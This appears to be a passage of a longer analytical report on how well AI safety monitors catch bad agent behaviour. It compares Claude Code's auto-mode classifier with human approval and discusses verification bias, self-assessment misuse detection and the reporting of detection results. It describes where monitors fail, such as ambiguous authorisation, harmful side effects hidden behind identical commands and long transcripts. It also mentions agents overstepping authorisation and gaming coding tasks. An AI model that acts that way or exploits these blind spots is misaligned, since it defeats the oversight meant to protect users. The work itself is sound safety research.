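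Anthropic reports elsewhere that Claude Code users reject 3% of permission prompts. As with a monitor's overall flag rate, this is roughly a ceiling on their FPR when dangerous commands are rare. The 3% also includes refusals unrelated to danger, such as when a user changes their mind. An earlier post, from March 2026, gave a rejection rate of 7%, so the ceiling depends on when Anthropic measured it and whose prompts it counted.

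The 97% approval rate is, on its own, weak evidence for Anthropic's suggestion that many users are clicking by reflex. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands. Users do reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents, but they have many more reasons to reject a plan than to reject a command as dangerous. The tester study is much better evidence of inattention, because every tester saw a command that they should have refused.

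Anthropic's March post reports an FPR of 0.4% for the classifier, or about 40 false blocks in 10,000 real tool calls by the company's employees. Allowing for sampling error, the true rate for traffic of that kind is between about 0.3% and 0.5%. The post doesn't say whether the 10,000 calls include ones that skip the classifier, such as file reads. If they do, the FPR among classified actions would be higher.

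The 17% miss rate in the same post represents nine of the 52 real overeager actions, which were actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. With so few cases, the 95% interval for the miss rate is about 9% to 30%, so the classifier's TPR on such actions could be anywhere from about 70% to 91%. The August study's 89% is within that range, although the commands in that study were clearly dangerous and the real overeager actions were often subtle.

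Together, these figures suggest that the classifier dominates the typical user, with both a higher TPR and a lower FPR.

| Rate | Figure | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| People's TPR | 13.6% | Paid testers, clearly dangerous commands |
| Classifier's TPR | 89.0% | The same commands |
| People's FPR | At most about 3% | Users' own prompts, 2026 |
| Classifier's FPR | 0.4% | Anthropic employees' calls, March 2026 |

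The four figures don't all describe the same people, commands and software. If they did, the FPRs wouldn't need to be matched. The bottom two rows come from different populations, and Anthropic changed the classifier between March and August, giving it more information about the user's environment and stricter rules on where data may go. Those changes could have raised or lowered its FPR. Employees of an AI company may also use the agent for different work than other customers do. Testers working on a project they didn't care about may have refused fewer harmless prompts than real users do, perhaps almost none. If the testers' FPR was below the classifier's, the classifier wouldn't dominate them.

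The classifier would still probably be the better choice. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous and the testers never refuse a harmless one. In 100,000 actions, the classifier would catch about 75 more dangerous actions than the testers and wrongly block about 400 harmless ones, or about five false blocks for each extra catch. If its true FPR were ten times as high, at 4%, there would be about 53 false blocks for each extra catch. Even that might be acceptable, because a false block usually requires only a retry.

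The FPR also leaves out most of the burden of manual approval, because it counts only the harmless commands a person refuses. The person has to stop and read every prompt, including the ones they approve. A user who approves 97 prompts and refuses three has been interrupted 100 times.

### Typical users and careful ones

The study compares the classifier with people who click through prompts, so its result can't be generalized to people who read each prompt closely. The March post describes auto mode as "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action manually. The August post still recommends that users review changes to important production systems themselves.

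Developers often approve agent actions without reading them closely, including developers who review code carefully. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 people who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. The sample wasn't representative, and the survey measured what people say they do rather than what they catch. But the finding makes it harder to attribute the testers' poor result to indifference among people paid to work on someone else's code.

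People caught much more in a different experiment. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people without a professional software background as they supervised a simulated agent through a day of everyday tasks. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. People who approved each action separately blocked 142 of 238 such actions, a TPR of about 60%. The study's automated reviewer, which wasn't Anthropic's classifier, blocked about 54%. The study had too few participants to show which was better.

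Three features of the experiment probably helped people catch overreach. It made up 39% of the actions, so participants encountered it often. There were only 18 prompts, so they had little time to become habituated. Everyone had also judged examples of each kind of consequence beforehand, so they knew what to look for. Yan also checked that the agent could finish the required actions. Completion stayed high in every group, so no group appeared vigilant just because it refused everything.

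A person's TPR therefore depends heavily on the conditions, and neither 13.6% nor 60% is a general figure for human review. The tester study's long sessions and rare dangers are the more realistic conditions for deciding on a default setting. Neither study provides much evidence about how the classifier would compare with a company's few trained reviewers who check only risky commands.

### Two stages as two operating points

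Auto mode's classifier works in two stages. In the first, a model gives a quick yes or no and is told to lean towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage gives the model the same input and asks it to reason carefully before deciding. The classifier blocks an action only if both stages flag it.

The March post reports error rates for the first stage alone and for the whole pipeline.

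| | FPR on 10,000 calls | Misses on 52 overeager actions | Misses on 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

These are two operating points, one at an FPR of 8.5% and a TPR of 93.4%, the other at 0.4% and 83%. The second stage can only remove flags, so adding it can't raise either rate. It clears about 95% of the harmless actions that reach it, and about 11% of the overeager ones. (A miss rate of 6.6% isn't possible for a single run on 52 actions, since three misses would be 5.8% and four would be 7.7%. It may be an average over several runs.)

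The second stage is worthwhile if the false blocks it prevents matter more than the catches it gives up. In 10,000 harmless actions and ten overeager ones, the first stage alone would catch about 9.3 of the ten and wrongly block 850 harmless actions. Both stages together would catch about 8.3 and wrongly block 40. Keeping the extra catch would therefore mean about 800 more false blocks, which is a lot unless the missed action is very harmful. The exact number of false blocks per extra catch is uncertain because the two miss rates come from so few cases.

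The two points also allow a rough comparison at users' FPR. Using only the first stage for a random third of actions, and both stages for the rest, would give an FPR of about 3% and a TPR of about 86%. Even if users refuse as many harmless prompts as the ceiling allows, the classifier's TPR at that FPR would be far above the testers' 13.6%. The populations still differ, but the gap is large enough to allow for considerable error in the estimates.

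False blocks also accumulate over a session, so the classifier needs its second stage to be practical for long tasks. At 0.4% per classified call, the chance of at least one false block in 100 harmless calls is about 33% if the errors are independent (1 − 0.996¹⁰⁰). With the first stage alone, that chance would be over 99.9%, with an average of 8.5 false blocks per 100 calls. At that rate, a session would reach the limit of 20 blocks after about 235 harmless calls on average, unless three blocks in a row stopped it sooner.

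The same arithmetic weakens one of the August post's customer stories. At Gusto, a payroll company, about 10% of sessions since mid-May included a denial, which Anthropic presents as evidence that the classifier is useful without slowing legitimate tasks. But an FPR of 0.4% would produce a denial in 10% of sessions even if no call was dangerous, provided each session had about 26 classified calls. Someone would have to read a sample of the denials to find out how many were correct.

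### When the authorisation is ambiguous

The classifier did much worse in an independent stress test. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests for routine work on software systems, such as cancelling a job or restarting a service. Each request made the user's aim clear but left open which items the agent could touch, how many, or how risky the change could be. They compared the classifier's decisions on individual actions with what the user had authorised.

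Among the 160 actions it read, the classifier missed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 31.9% of the authorised ones. Its TPR was therefore about 30%, slightly below its FPR, so flagging actions at random would have done as well.

The counts in Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* imply that 91 of the 160 actions were unauthorised and 69 were authorised, and that the classifier blocked 27 of the unauthorised actions and 22 of the authorised ones. Precision was 27 / 49, or 55%, slightly below the 57% base rate of unauthorised actions. The interval for TPR minus FPR runs from about −17 to +12 percentage points, or wider if actions from the same session resemble each other. The classifier may therefore have had some skill on these tasks, but not much.

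The classifier may have responded more to how dangerous a task looked than to whether the user had authorised the action. According to Machine Heart, the false positive rate rose from 9.2% on low-risk tasks to 34.8% on high-risk ones. These figures cover all 253 actions that changed something, including 93 edits to files inside the project, which auto mode allows without consulting the classifier. Counting those edits, auto mode missed 81.0% of the unauthorised actions. The extra misses occur because the classifier doesn't check those edits, so changing its threshold would not remove them.

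Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between their miss rate and Anthropic's 17% to "a fundamentally different workload rather than a contradiction". The false-positive rates support this explanation. If the classifier blocks 31.9% of harmless actions like theirs, such actions can make up at most about 1.3% of the employees' 10,000 calls, because that share alone would produce the entire 0.4% false-positive rate. Cases this ambiguous must be rare in ordinary traffic, at least at Anthropic.

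Rare cases can still account for much of the harm. In most of the real misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. The stress test consists almost entirely of such judgments about consent. Its results are a poor estimate of how often auto mode fails in normal use, but they do show why users should spell out what the agent may touch before giving it a vague request.

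In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a second kind of task on which auto mode performed at chance. They built 102 pairs of tasks. The two tasks in each pair had the same request and the same command, and differed only in whether a program called by the command did something harmful. For example, a clean-up command may delete temporary files in one project and source code in another. Auto mode blocked the crucial command in four of the 102 harmful tasks and four of the 102 harmless ones (3.9% each).

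Wu, Chen and colleagues ran auto mode with an OpenAI model as its classifier, so these aren't the error rates of the product that Anthropic ships. The equal rates are still informative, because a monitor that reads the same text in both cases can't tell them apart, and changing its threshold only moves it along the diagonal. They also tested their own system, which runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace and shows a reviewing model the effects. It blocked the command in 84.3% of the harmful tasks and 1.0% of the harmless ones. Without the report of effects, the same reviewer blocked the command in 61.8% of the harmless tasks.

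The tester study used clearly dangerous commands, so it can't show how people would compare with the classifier on either kind of task. A user who knows what they meant by a vague request has information that the classifier lacks, so people might do better than the classifier on such requests if they read the prompt.

### The August post's other comparisons

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review. Of the manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. A model graded the harm on a ten-point scale, and "serious" meant a score of at least 7. The manually approved sessions had the higher rate at every severity level tested.

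This comparison improves on the tester study by looking at harm in real work. But both percentages are shares of *flagged* sessions, and the post doesn't report what share of each mode's sessions the pipeline flagged. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, and the pipeline flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 4,000 auto mode ones. Those would include 63 harmful manual sessions and 96 harmful auto mode ones, so auto mode would look worse. The ranking reverses if the pipeline flags auto mode sessions more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones. It might flag them more often because they run longer, or less often because the classifier stops the actions that would attract a flag.

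Users also chose their own modes. People who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work, which would make manual approval look worse than it is. A fairer comparison would use harmful actions per 1,000 sessions or actions, for similar tasks in both modes, and would include a check of a random sample of sessions the pipeline hadn't flagged.

A separate test of resistance to malicious instructions provides little evidence about the classifier, because the models resisted almost every attempt without it. Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, ran 72 scenarios ten times each against three Claude models in auto mode, and no attempt succeeded. With permission checks turned off, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was still only 0.09%, or about two successes in 2,160 attempts if that average covers the same three models.

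The last comparison is between two versions of the classifier. The evaluation company Apollo Research tested auto mode against synthetic attacks, Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, and Apollo tested it again, partly on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Using unseen attacks guards against mistaking improvement on familiar attacks for general improvement. But the post doesn't report an FPR for either version, so some or all of the improvement could come from a lower threshold. In the March figures, moving from the full pipeline towards the first stage alone raises the FPR by about 0.8 points for each point of TPR gained. At that rate, cutting the miss rate by five points would raise the FPR by about four points, from 0.4% to more than 4%.

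Some signs suggest that the classifier really did improve. Anthropic gave it new information, such as whether a code repository is public, which could help it tell a routine upload from a leak. On the unseen attacks, the new version also missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Lowering the threshold alone can't make a classifier miss attacks it used to catch, so something else must have changed, even if only random variation in the model's answers. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) lists blocking too much among the trade-offs for developers of such monitors, but it gives no rates either. Anthropic could settle the matter by running both versions on the same 10,000 ordinary calls and publishing the two FPRs.

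## Counting the misses: how anyone knows how many bad cases there were

A monitor's FPR on live traffic is fairly easy to estimate, because almost all the traffic is harmless and reviewers can read whatever the monitor flags. The TPR is much harder to estimate, because usually nobody reads the cases the monitor missed.

### The sessions nobody reads

Suppose a company's agents run 100,000 sessions in a month. The monitor flags 1,000 of them, and reviewers read them all and confirm that 50 are bad. The monitor missed two or three other bad sessions if its TPR is 95%, but 200 if its TPR is 20%. The reviewers would see the same 1,000 sessions either way, so they couldn't work out the number of misses by reading more carefully. The FPR wouldn't help either, since it is about 0.95% in both cases.

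Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. Patients who test positive for a disease often get a biopsy, but most who test negative don't, so doctors mainly learn whether the positive results were right. A TPR calculated only from patients who had the biopsy will be close to 100%, even if the test is poor.

Reading some unflagged sessions helps, but only if the calculation gives them the right weight. Suppose the reviewers pick 990 of the 99,000 unflagged sessions at random and find one bad one. Adding up everything they have read gives 50 catches out of 51 bad sessions, a TPR of 98%. But they read only one unflagged session in 100, so the one they found stands for about 100 misses. With C confirmed catches, U unflagged sessions, and b bad ones among n read at random, a better estimate is

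TPR ≈ C / (C + U × b / n).

The estimated TPR here is 50 / 150, or 33%, but it is very uncertain. Finding one bad session in 990 is compatible with about three to 550 misses, so the TPR could be anywhere from 8% to 95%.

### How many unflagged sessions to read

Often a sample of unflagged sessions will contain no bad ones at all. If the monitor missed M sessions, the chance that a random sample of n includes none of them is about

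(1 − n / U)^M.

The reviewers can rule out any M that makes this chance smaller than 5%. The table shows which values of M remain for the company with 50 catches and 99,000 unflagged sessions if every sampled session is harmless.

| Unflagged sessions read | Misses there could still be | TPR is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 294 | 15% |
| 5,000 | 57 | 47% |
| 10,000 | 28 | 64% |
| 50,000 | 4 | 93% |

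To show that the TPR is at least 95%, the reviewers would have to read about 62,500 unflagged sessions without finding a bad one. Two people who each read 50 sessions a day would need 625 working days, and the company would presumably have replaced the monitor by then.

The rarer the bad cases, the larger the sample has to be. If the company had ten times as much traffic but the same number of bad sessions, a clean sample of 10,000 would only show that the TPR was at least about 15%, because the bound depends on the share of unflagged traffic that somebody reads. Measuring the TPR therefore takes much more work than measuring the FPR, where the number of harmless cases needed depends on the budget and not on the amount of traffic.

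Reviewers can save some effort by using the monitor's scores. Suppose 5,000 of the unflagged sessions scored just below the threshold. The reviewers read 1,000 of these and find four bad ones, which suggests about 20 misses in that group. They then read 1,000 of the other 94,000 and find none. This is a good way to learn what a lower threshold would catch, but there could still be about 280 misses among the low-scoring sessions. Those are the most worrying kind because the monitor rated them very likely to be harmless.

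Most companies won't read tens of thousands of harmless sessions to find a handful of misses. They rely on substitutes for a full review, such as employee reports, another monitor's verdicts, or bad cases they constructed themselves.

### What employees noticed

In March 2026, OpenAI reported that its monitor for internal coding agents had flagged everything employees had independently reported, along with cases they hadn't. The company acknowledged that it couldn't yet confidently measure how often the monitor missed misbehaviour in real traffic.

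The comparison with employees' reports has some value, because any reported case that the monitor hadn't flagged would have proved a miss, and there were none. How strong this evidence is depends partly on the number of reports. If ten reports were a random sample of all the bad cases, and the monitor had flagged all ten, its TPR would be at least 74% with 95% confidence. Raising that lower bound to 95% would take 59 reports, all of them flagged.

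The sessions employees report are very unlikely to be a random sample, though. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, an assessment by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, objects that the result is weak evidence if employees only catch obvious misbehaviour. Suppose there were 250 bad sessions, 50 blatant and 200 subtle, and the monitor caught all the blatant ones and none of the subtle ones. If employees reported ten sessions, all blatant, the monitor would have flagged 100% of the reported sessions but only 20% of all the bad ones.

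The bias can also go the other way. An employee who asked for one thing and got another may notice a problem that isn't visible in the transcript, and a monitor would do worse on those reports than on bad cases in general. Anyone who estimates the TPR from employees' reports has to assume that the cases people notice are no easier or harder for the monitor to catch than the ones they don't. That assumption is hard to check without knowing about the cases nobody noticed.

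### Agreement with a stronger monitor

Another model can read far more traffic than people can. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that Anthropic uses to find misuse of Claude. After each of Claude's responses, the system adds a short instruction to assess the conversation. Claude records whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, the kind of harm, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, with a one-sentence explanation. This takes little extra compute because the processed conversation is still in memory.

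On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at an FPR of 1%. The stronger classifier is a prompted model whose flags are treated as ground truth. The 78% is therefore recall relative to another monitor, which can differ a lot from the TPR.

Suppose 1,000 of a million conversations are bad. The stronger classifier flags 750 conversations, 600 of them bad and 150 harmless. Self-assessment flags 78% of the 750, or 585. Between 435 and 585 of these are bad, depending on how many of the 150 false alarms they include. Self-assessment may also have caught none, some or all of the 400 bad conversations that the stronger classifier missed. Its TPR could therefore be as low as 43.5% or as high as 98.5%.

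The FPR has a similar problem if it is also based on the stronger classifier's verdicts. Any bad conversation that self-assessment catches and the stronger classifier misses would then count as a false alarm. This would penalise self-assessment for finding what existing monitors overlook, which is one of the best things a new monitor can do. The problem may matter in practice, because Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods hadn't identified.

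Agreement is also weaker evidence when one monitor has learned from another. According to 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！* (2026), a Chinese news report on the method, Anthropic trained self-assessment on examples written by a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, and later rewarded Claude for giving priorities close to that model's. If the stronger classifier misses the same kinds of harmful conversations as Mythos Preview, self-assessment may have learned to miss them too, and the two would agree that those conversations were harmless.

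In an experiment that partly addresses this concern, Anthropic removed all examples of cyberattacks or financial fraud from the training data. 凤凰网 reports that the catch rate on the missing category hardly fell. So the model was applying some general understanding of harm, not only copying its teacher's verdicts on familiar cases. But the experiment can't reveal a blind spot that all the models share.

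Self-assessment caught 78% of the conversations that the stronger classifier flagged and 94% of those it rated high-priority, so the catch rate for the rest depends on how many were high-priority. If half were, self-assessment caught 62% of the rest. If a tenth were, it caught about 76%. The 94% is reassuring about conversations that the stronger classifier rated high-priority, but a serious conversation that it did not rate that way would be among the rest, or not flagged at all.

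Relative recall is still the right measure for some decisions. If Anthropic already trusts the stronger classifier and wants one that uses less computation, it needs to know how many of the stronger classifier's flags it would lose. 凤凰网 reports that self-assessment adds under 2% to computation, while some separate safety models use almost a quarter as much computing power as the system they monitor. Losing 22% of the flags might be acceptable for that saving. Relative recall is also useful for comparing versions of a monitor. In a test of four model sizes at the same FPR of 1%, relative recall rose from about 16% for the smallest to 96% for the largest. Errors in the reference labels are unlikely to explain a gap that large.

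Labelling random samples of the conversations that both monitors flagged, and of those that only one flagged, could bring relative recall closer to a TPR. This would replace much of the uncertainty in the example above with estimates. It would still miss any bad conversations that neither monitor flagged, and finding those takes the same very large samples as before.

A miss matters less if the monitor has many chances to catch the same user. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic's system groups each day's flags by account and sends accounts with several serious flags to its safety team. If self-assessment catches 78% of bad conversations and its errors are independent, it will flag at least two of an account's five bad conversations 99% of the time. But a user whose wording fools the monitor once may fool it every time. Grouping also changes the count of catches. More than 100,000 serious violations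 involving child abuse came from a single customer, so they count as more than 100,000 catches if each violation is counted, but only one if each customer is.

### Constructed cases

If testers write the bad cases themselves, they know exactly how many there are. Anthropic used synthetic conversations to test a classifier that flags harmful conversations about nuclear weapons. It caught almost 95% of the harmful ones and raised no false alarms on the harmless ones. Real conversations of this kind are rare, so it would be hard to collect enough for a test.

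The result applies to the exchanges in the test and others like them. If real bad cases come in several kinds, the monitor's TPR is the average of its TPRs on each kind, weighted by how common each kind is:

TPR = w₁ × TPR₁ + w₂ × TPR₂ + …

The testers choose the mix of bad cases in a constructed test, but in real traffic the mix depends on the people or models that misbehave. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of cases of the kinds the testers thought of and 10% of cases of a kind they didn't. If the second kind makes up 40% of real bad cases, the monitor's TPR in use is 61%. Adding more test cases of the familiar kinds would make the 95% estimate more precise but no closer to 61%.

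Constructed cases can be too easy in ways that are hard to notice. A model asked to write harmful conversations tends to write ones that other models recognise as harmful. An agent told to steal data may announce its plan first, and a monitor can catch it by reading the announcement. A test can also be harder than real life, particularly if the testers searched for cases the monitor would miss or concentrated on ambiguous requests, as in the stress test of auto mode.

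Replaying real incidents avoids some of this. OpenAI evaluates its current internal monitoring on both recorded incidents and simulated attacks. Recorded incidents are realistic, but they include only the ones that were detected, so verification bias still applies. If the old monitor found most of them, a new monitor that resembles it will do well on them. Incidents discovered through their consequences, such as a missing file or an unexplained bill, make better test cases because their discovery didn't depend on a monitor.

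### From a flag to a person

A monitor that reads transcripts after the event (GovAI calls this offline monitoring) can't prevent anything by itself, so it has to flag the transcript for someone who can respond. Companies often put filters between the monitor and the reviewers to reduce false alarms, but those filters can also discard real attacks.

GovAI assessed what Anthropic and OpenAI had published about their monitoring of internal agents, and knew of no other company that had published anything on this. It concluded that outsiders couldn't judge how effective either company's monitoring was. Anthropic had reported how often its monitors flagged synthetic attacks, but not how many of those flags passed the later filters and reached a person.

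The difference can be large. Suppose a company monitors 95% of its agents' output. Its monitor flags 90% of the attacks in that output, later filters keep 70% of those, and reviewers recognise 80% of the attacks that reach them. The share of attacks that lead to a response is

0.95 × 0.90 × 0.70 × 0.80 = 48%.

The company could truthfully report that its monitor catches 90% of attacks, although fewer than half of them would lead to any action.

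GovAI's five recommendations would supply most of the figures for this calculation. Companies should:

1. report how much of their models' output they monitor in each type of deployment;
2. report how many synthetic attacks get through the whole pipeline to human review;
3. report how many of those the reviewers escalate;
4. report how long it takes to detect an attack;
5. make the synthetic attacks resemble the attacks that a misaligned model might really carry out.

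The breakdown by deployment type matters because bad cases may be concentrated in deployments the monitor doesn't cover. In March 2026, OpenAI put the share of internal coding traffic outside its monitor's coverage at less than 0.1%, mostly from bespoke or local setups. That share is small, but 0.1% of 100,000 sessions is 100 sessions, and if only ten of the 100,000 were bad, all ten could be among those 100.

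The recommendation about reviewers is probably the hardest to follow. Reviewers who know that a transcript is a test will read it more carefully, so the company has to mix synthetic attacks into the normal queue without telling them. The result also depends on how many false alarms are in the queue, since people who have just read 200 harmless transcripts are more likely to dismiss the next one. None of the five recommendations includes reporting the number of false alarms. A pipeline that sent every transcript to a person would do very well on the second, and the third would reveal the problem only if the reviewers were overwhelmed. Companies should also report how many harmless transcripts their reviewers read for each real problem they find.

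Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on evaluations of the company's automated offline monitoring and covers the monitoring of models during training, evaluations and use. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published that September, explains how the company will investigate and disclose misbehaviour by its models, and includes six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. Reports of such behaviour show outsiders what kinds of misbehaviour occur, and testers can use them to build more realistic cases. They can't provide a miss rate, because they describe only behaviour that was discovered.

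OpenAI's October account of its monitoring also covers audits of current internal traffic. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), published on December 3, discusses the monitoring of internal deployments alongside tests and adversarial audits. Audits of live traffic are the most direct way to look for misses. To judge such an audit, a reader would need to know how the auditors chose the sessions, how many of those sessions the monitor had not flagged, and how many of the unflagged sessions were bad.

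### When reviewers disagree about what is bad

All these methods assume that a reviewer can tell whether a case is bad by reading it. Suppose a coding agent deletes a failing test without giving a reason. The agent may have been hiding a bug, or the test may have been out of date. Two reviewers who read the transcript could reasonably disagree about whether this was misbehaviour.

Disputed cases affect both the catch rate and the false alarm rate. Suppose reviewers agree that 100 cases in a test set are bad and 900 are harmless, but disagree about another 50. The monitor flags 90 of the bad cases, 9 of the harmless ones and 30 of the disputed ones.

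| How testers treat the disputed cases | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as bad | 80% | 1% |
| Count them as harmless | 90% | 4.1% |
| Leave them out | 90% | 1% |

The monitor and its flags are the same in every row. Counting the disputed cases as harmless makes the FPR four times as high, which would put the monitor over a budget of 2%. Leaving them out gives the better figure for both rates. Testers may have good reason to leave them out, since a case without a clear answer isn't a fair test, but the monitor will still encounter such cases in use. A fair report would give the number of disputed cases and how many the monitor flagged, so that readers can work out all three rows.

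Reviewers' mistakes can badly distort the results of an audit of unflagged sessions. Suppose the company from the first example has reviewers read 10,000 of its 99,000 unflagged sessions, and they wrongly mark one harmless session in 1,000 as bad. Even if the monitor missed nothing, they will report about ten misses, which scales up to about 99 across all unflagged sessions, and the monitor's TPR will appear to be 34% instead of 100%. A second reviewer can check those ten sessions for mistakes in an hour or two.

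Bad sessions that the reviewers fail to recognise are harder to correct for. If they recognise only half of the bad sessions they read, a clean sample of 10,000 is consistent with up to 57 misses instead of 28, and the minimum TPR falls from 64% to 47%. The company can estimate how many its reviewers overlook by adding constructed bad sessions to the sample, although real ones may be more subtle.

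Testers often defend their labels by reporting how often two reviewers agreed, but this figure can be misleading when bad cases are rare. Two reviewers who each marked a random 1% of sessions as bad would agree about 98% of the time, because both would call almost everything harmless. A more informative figure is the share of sessions marked bad by either reviewer that were marked bad by both. For the two random reviewers, that would be about one in 200.

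## How research papers on AI monitors report detection

Seven papers from 2025 and 2026 report how well monitors detect bad behaviour in several ways. *AutoMonitor-Bench* and *Paranoid Monitors* (Yang, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026), a smaller study of long transcripts, test monitors that read the work of agents and models. Three papers describe Anthropic's misuse classifiers: *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), its successor *Constitutional Classifiers++*, and work by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues on monitors that need little compute. Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) covers probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Tehabsim and colleagues compare jailbreak detectors.

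These papers cover several kinds of monitor and describe their tests in enough detail to check, but they aren't a random sample, so they can't show how common any practice is in the field.

| Paper | Bad cases | Harmless cases | Curve or point | FPR | Baselines matched? | Base rate assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AutoMonitor-Bench* | 1,505 | 1,505 | One point per model and prompt | Whatever each model produced | No | None |
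| *Paranoid Monitors* | At most 20 per length and position | One twin per bad case | Gap between average scores, with AUROC in an appendix | None | Same transcripts, different instructions | None |
| Sharma and colleagues | 5,681 | 5,000 real conversations | One point per system | 0.38 points above the unguarded model | No, but better on both errors | None |
| *Constitutional Classifiers++* | About 7,000 | WildChat and a month of live traffic | One point per system | 0.1% on WildChat | Yes | None |
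| Cunningham, Peng and colleagues | About 6,500 | Several sets, some deliberately hard | Full curves | 0.1% to 10% | Yes, along the curves | "Negligible" |
| Kramár and colleagues | Five sets, up to 17,108 each | 33,132 short and 812 long prompts, plus borderline ones | One point per method | 0.1% to 1.9% on short ordinary prompts | No, ranked by a weighted score | Very low |
| Tehabsim and colleagues | Twelve kinds of attack | 500 prompts from each of two real sources | Points at two budgets, plus AUROC | 1% and 5% | Yes | Low |

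The last column has no numeric entries, so readers must supply a base rate to calculate precision. Among the papers discussed earlier, StepShield did assume a base rate (8.1%), Gao fixed false-positive budgets in advance, and Advani compared monitors that flagged the same share of cases.

### One point per monitor

*AutoMonitor-Bench* gives 22 language models the same 3,010 responses and asks each model whether a response contains misbehaviour. Most were cheap models from 2025 or earlier, so their results are weak evidence about current ones. Miss rates ran from under 10% to about 70%, and false-positive rates varied about as widely. GPT-5-Mini had the lowest miss rate and GPT-oss-120b had the lowest false-positive rate, but each ranked 19th on the other measure.

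A test set in which half the cases are bad is an efficient way to measure the true and false positive rates (TPR and FPR), since neither depends on the base rate. With 1,505 harmless cases, an FPR of 1% would produce about 15 false alarms, which is enough for a rough estimate. But precision on such a test set doesn't carry over to real traffic. After training on the benchmark's full training set, the small Qwen monitor missed almost no insecure code and flagged 2% of harmless code. At those rates, 98% of its flags would be right if half of all programs were insecure, but fewer than 5% would be right if one program in 1,000 were.

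Across the 22 models, lower miss rates tended to go with higher false-positive rates (correlation −0.54), which the paper describes as an inherent tension between safety and usefulness. Moving a single monitor's threshold does trade one error for the other, but the correlation compares 22 different monitors at one operating point each. Many of them had higher rates of both errors than another model, which a difference in thresholds can't explain.

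Changing the prompt mostly moved the operating point. When the researchers asked monitors to quote evidence, the monitors missed fewer safety violations but raised many more false alarms. Adding worked examples had a similar effect. Kramár and colleagues saw much the same result with nine prompts for Gemini models, none of which beat the original on both types of error.

Reporting one point can also make an improvement look like a failure. Before training, the Qwen monitor caught 51% of the cases in which a model had gamed a coding task, and flagged 35% of the harmless ones. After training on 153,581 examples of other kinds of misbehaviour, it caught 30% and flagged 7%. *AutoMonitor-Bench* treats the lower catch rate as evidence that training doesn't generalise. But if we randomly discarded the untrained monitor's flags until its FPR fell to 7%, it would catch only about 10% of the bad cases,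 compared with the trained monitor's 30%. If we instead added random flags to the trained monitor's output until its FPR reached 35%, it would catch 51%, the same as the untrained monitor. Training therefore seems to have made the monitor better at detecting gaming at low FPRs, although catching 30% is still poor.

The benchmark could have produced curves from the same cases by asking for a score instead of a yes or no.

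### Long transcripts and harmless twins

*Paranoid Monitors* tests whether monitors can handle long transcripts of an agent's work. The agent reads a user's emails and pays the friends the user owes money. In the bad transcripts it does something wrong, such as paying the wrong person, and each bad transcript is paired with a matching one that lacks the violation. The researchers added irrelevant searches to make some transcripts longer than 50,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Seven Claude models then rated how suspicious each transcript was, from 1 to 5.

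The paper's main measure is the "suspicion gap", the average score of the bad transcripts minus the average score of the harmless ones. According to the abstract, standard monitors gave harmless transcripts higher scores than bad ones once the transcripts passed 30,000 tokens. The failure in the results section is milder, since the gap for Claude Sonnet 4.5 only shrank to nearly zero in the longest transcripts. An alternative monitor, which extracts the relevant facts and judges only those, kept the gap above 1.5 for most kinds of violation.

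The suspicion gap doesn't show how many bad cases a monitor would catch at an acceptable FPR. Suppose monitors A and B, from the discussion of operating curves, give only two scores, 1 and 5. Monitor A gives a 5 to 40% of bad cases and a 1 to everything else. Monitor B gives a 1 to 40% of harmless cases and a 5 to everything else. Both have a gap of 1.6, but A catches 40% of bad cases with no false alarms, while B catches fewer than 2% at an FPR of 1%.

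A monitor can be useful even if its average scores for bad and harmless transcripts are the same. If half the bad transcripts score 5, the other half score 1 and every harmless one scores 3, both averages are 3. Flagging only the transcripts that score 5 would still catch half the bad ones with no false alarms.

The researchers preferred the gap to AUROC because they wanted to detect monitors that grow more suspicious of everything as transcripts get longer. But the gap misses a uniform rise in scores just as AUROC does, because both averages rise together. Reporting the FPR at a fixed threshold for each length would show the problem directly. Since scores run from 1 to 5, only four thresholds are useful. The estimates would be rough, because each combination of length and violation type has at most 60 harmless transcripts. Even with no false alarms among 60, the true FPR could be nearly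 5%.

The two monitors also had different instructions. The alternative monitor's first step used a prompt written for the kind of violation being tested. The standard monitor had a general prompt, with an instruction that actions without explicit authorisation aren't suspicious. Some of the violations were little more than unauthorised spending, so this instruction may explain part of the standard monitor's poor result. Claude Haiku 4.5 also refused to assess any of the shorter transcripts in which the agent split up a prohibited payment, so it produced no scores to average for them.

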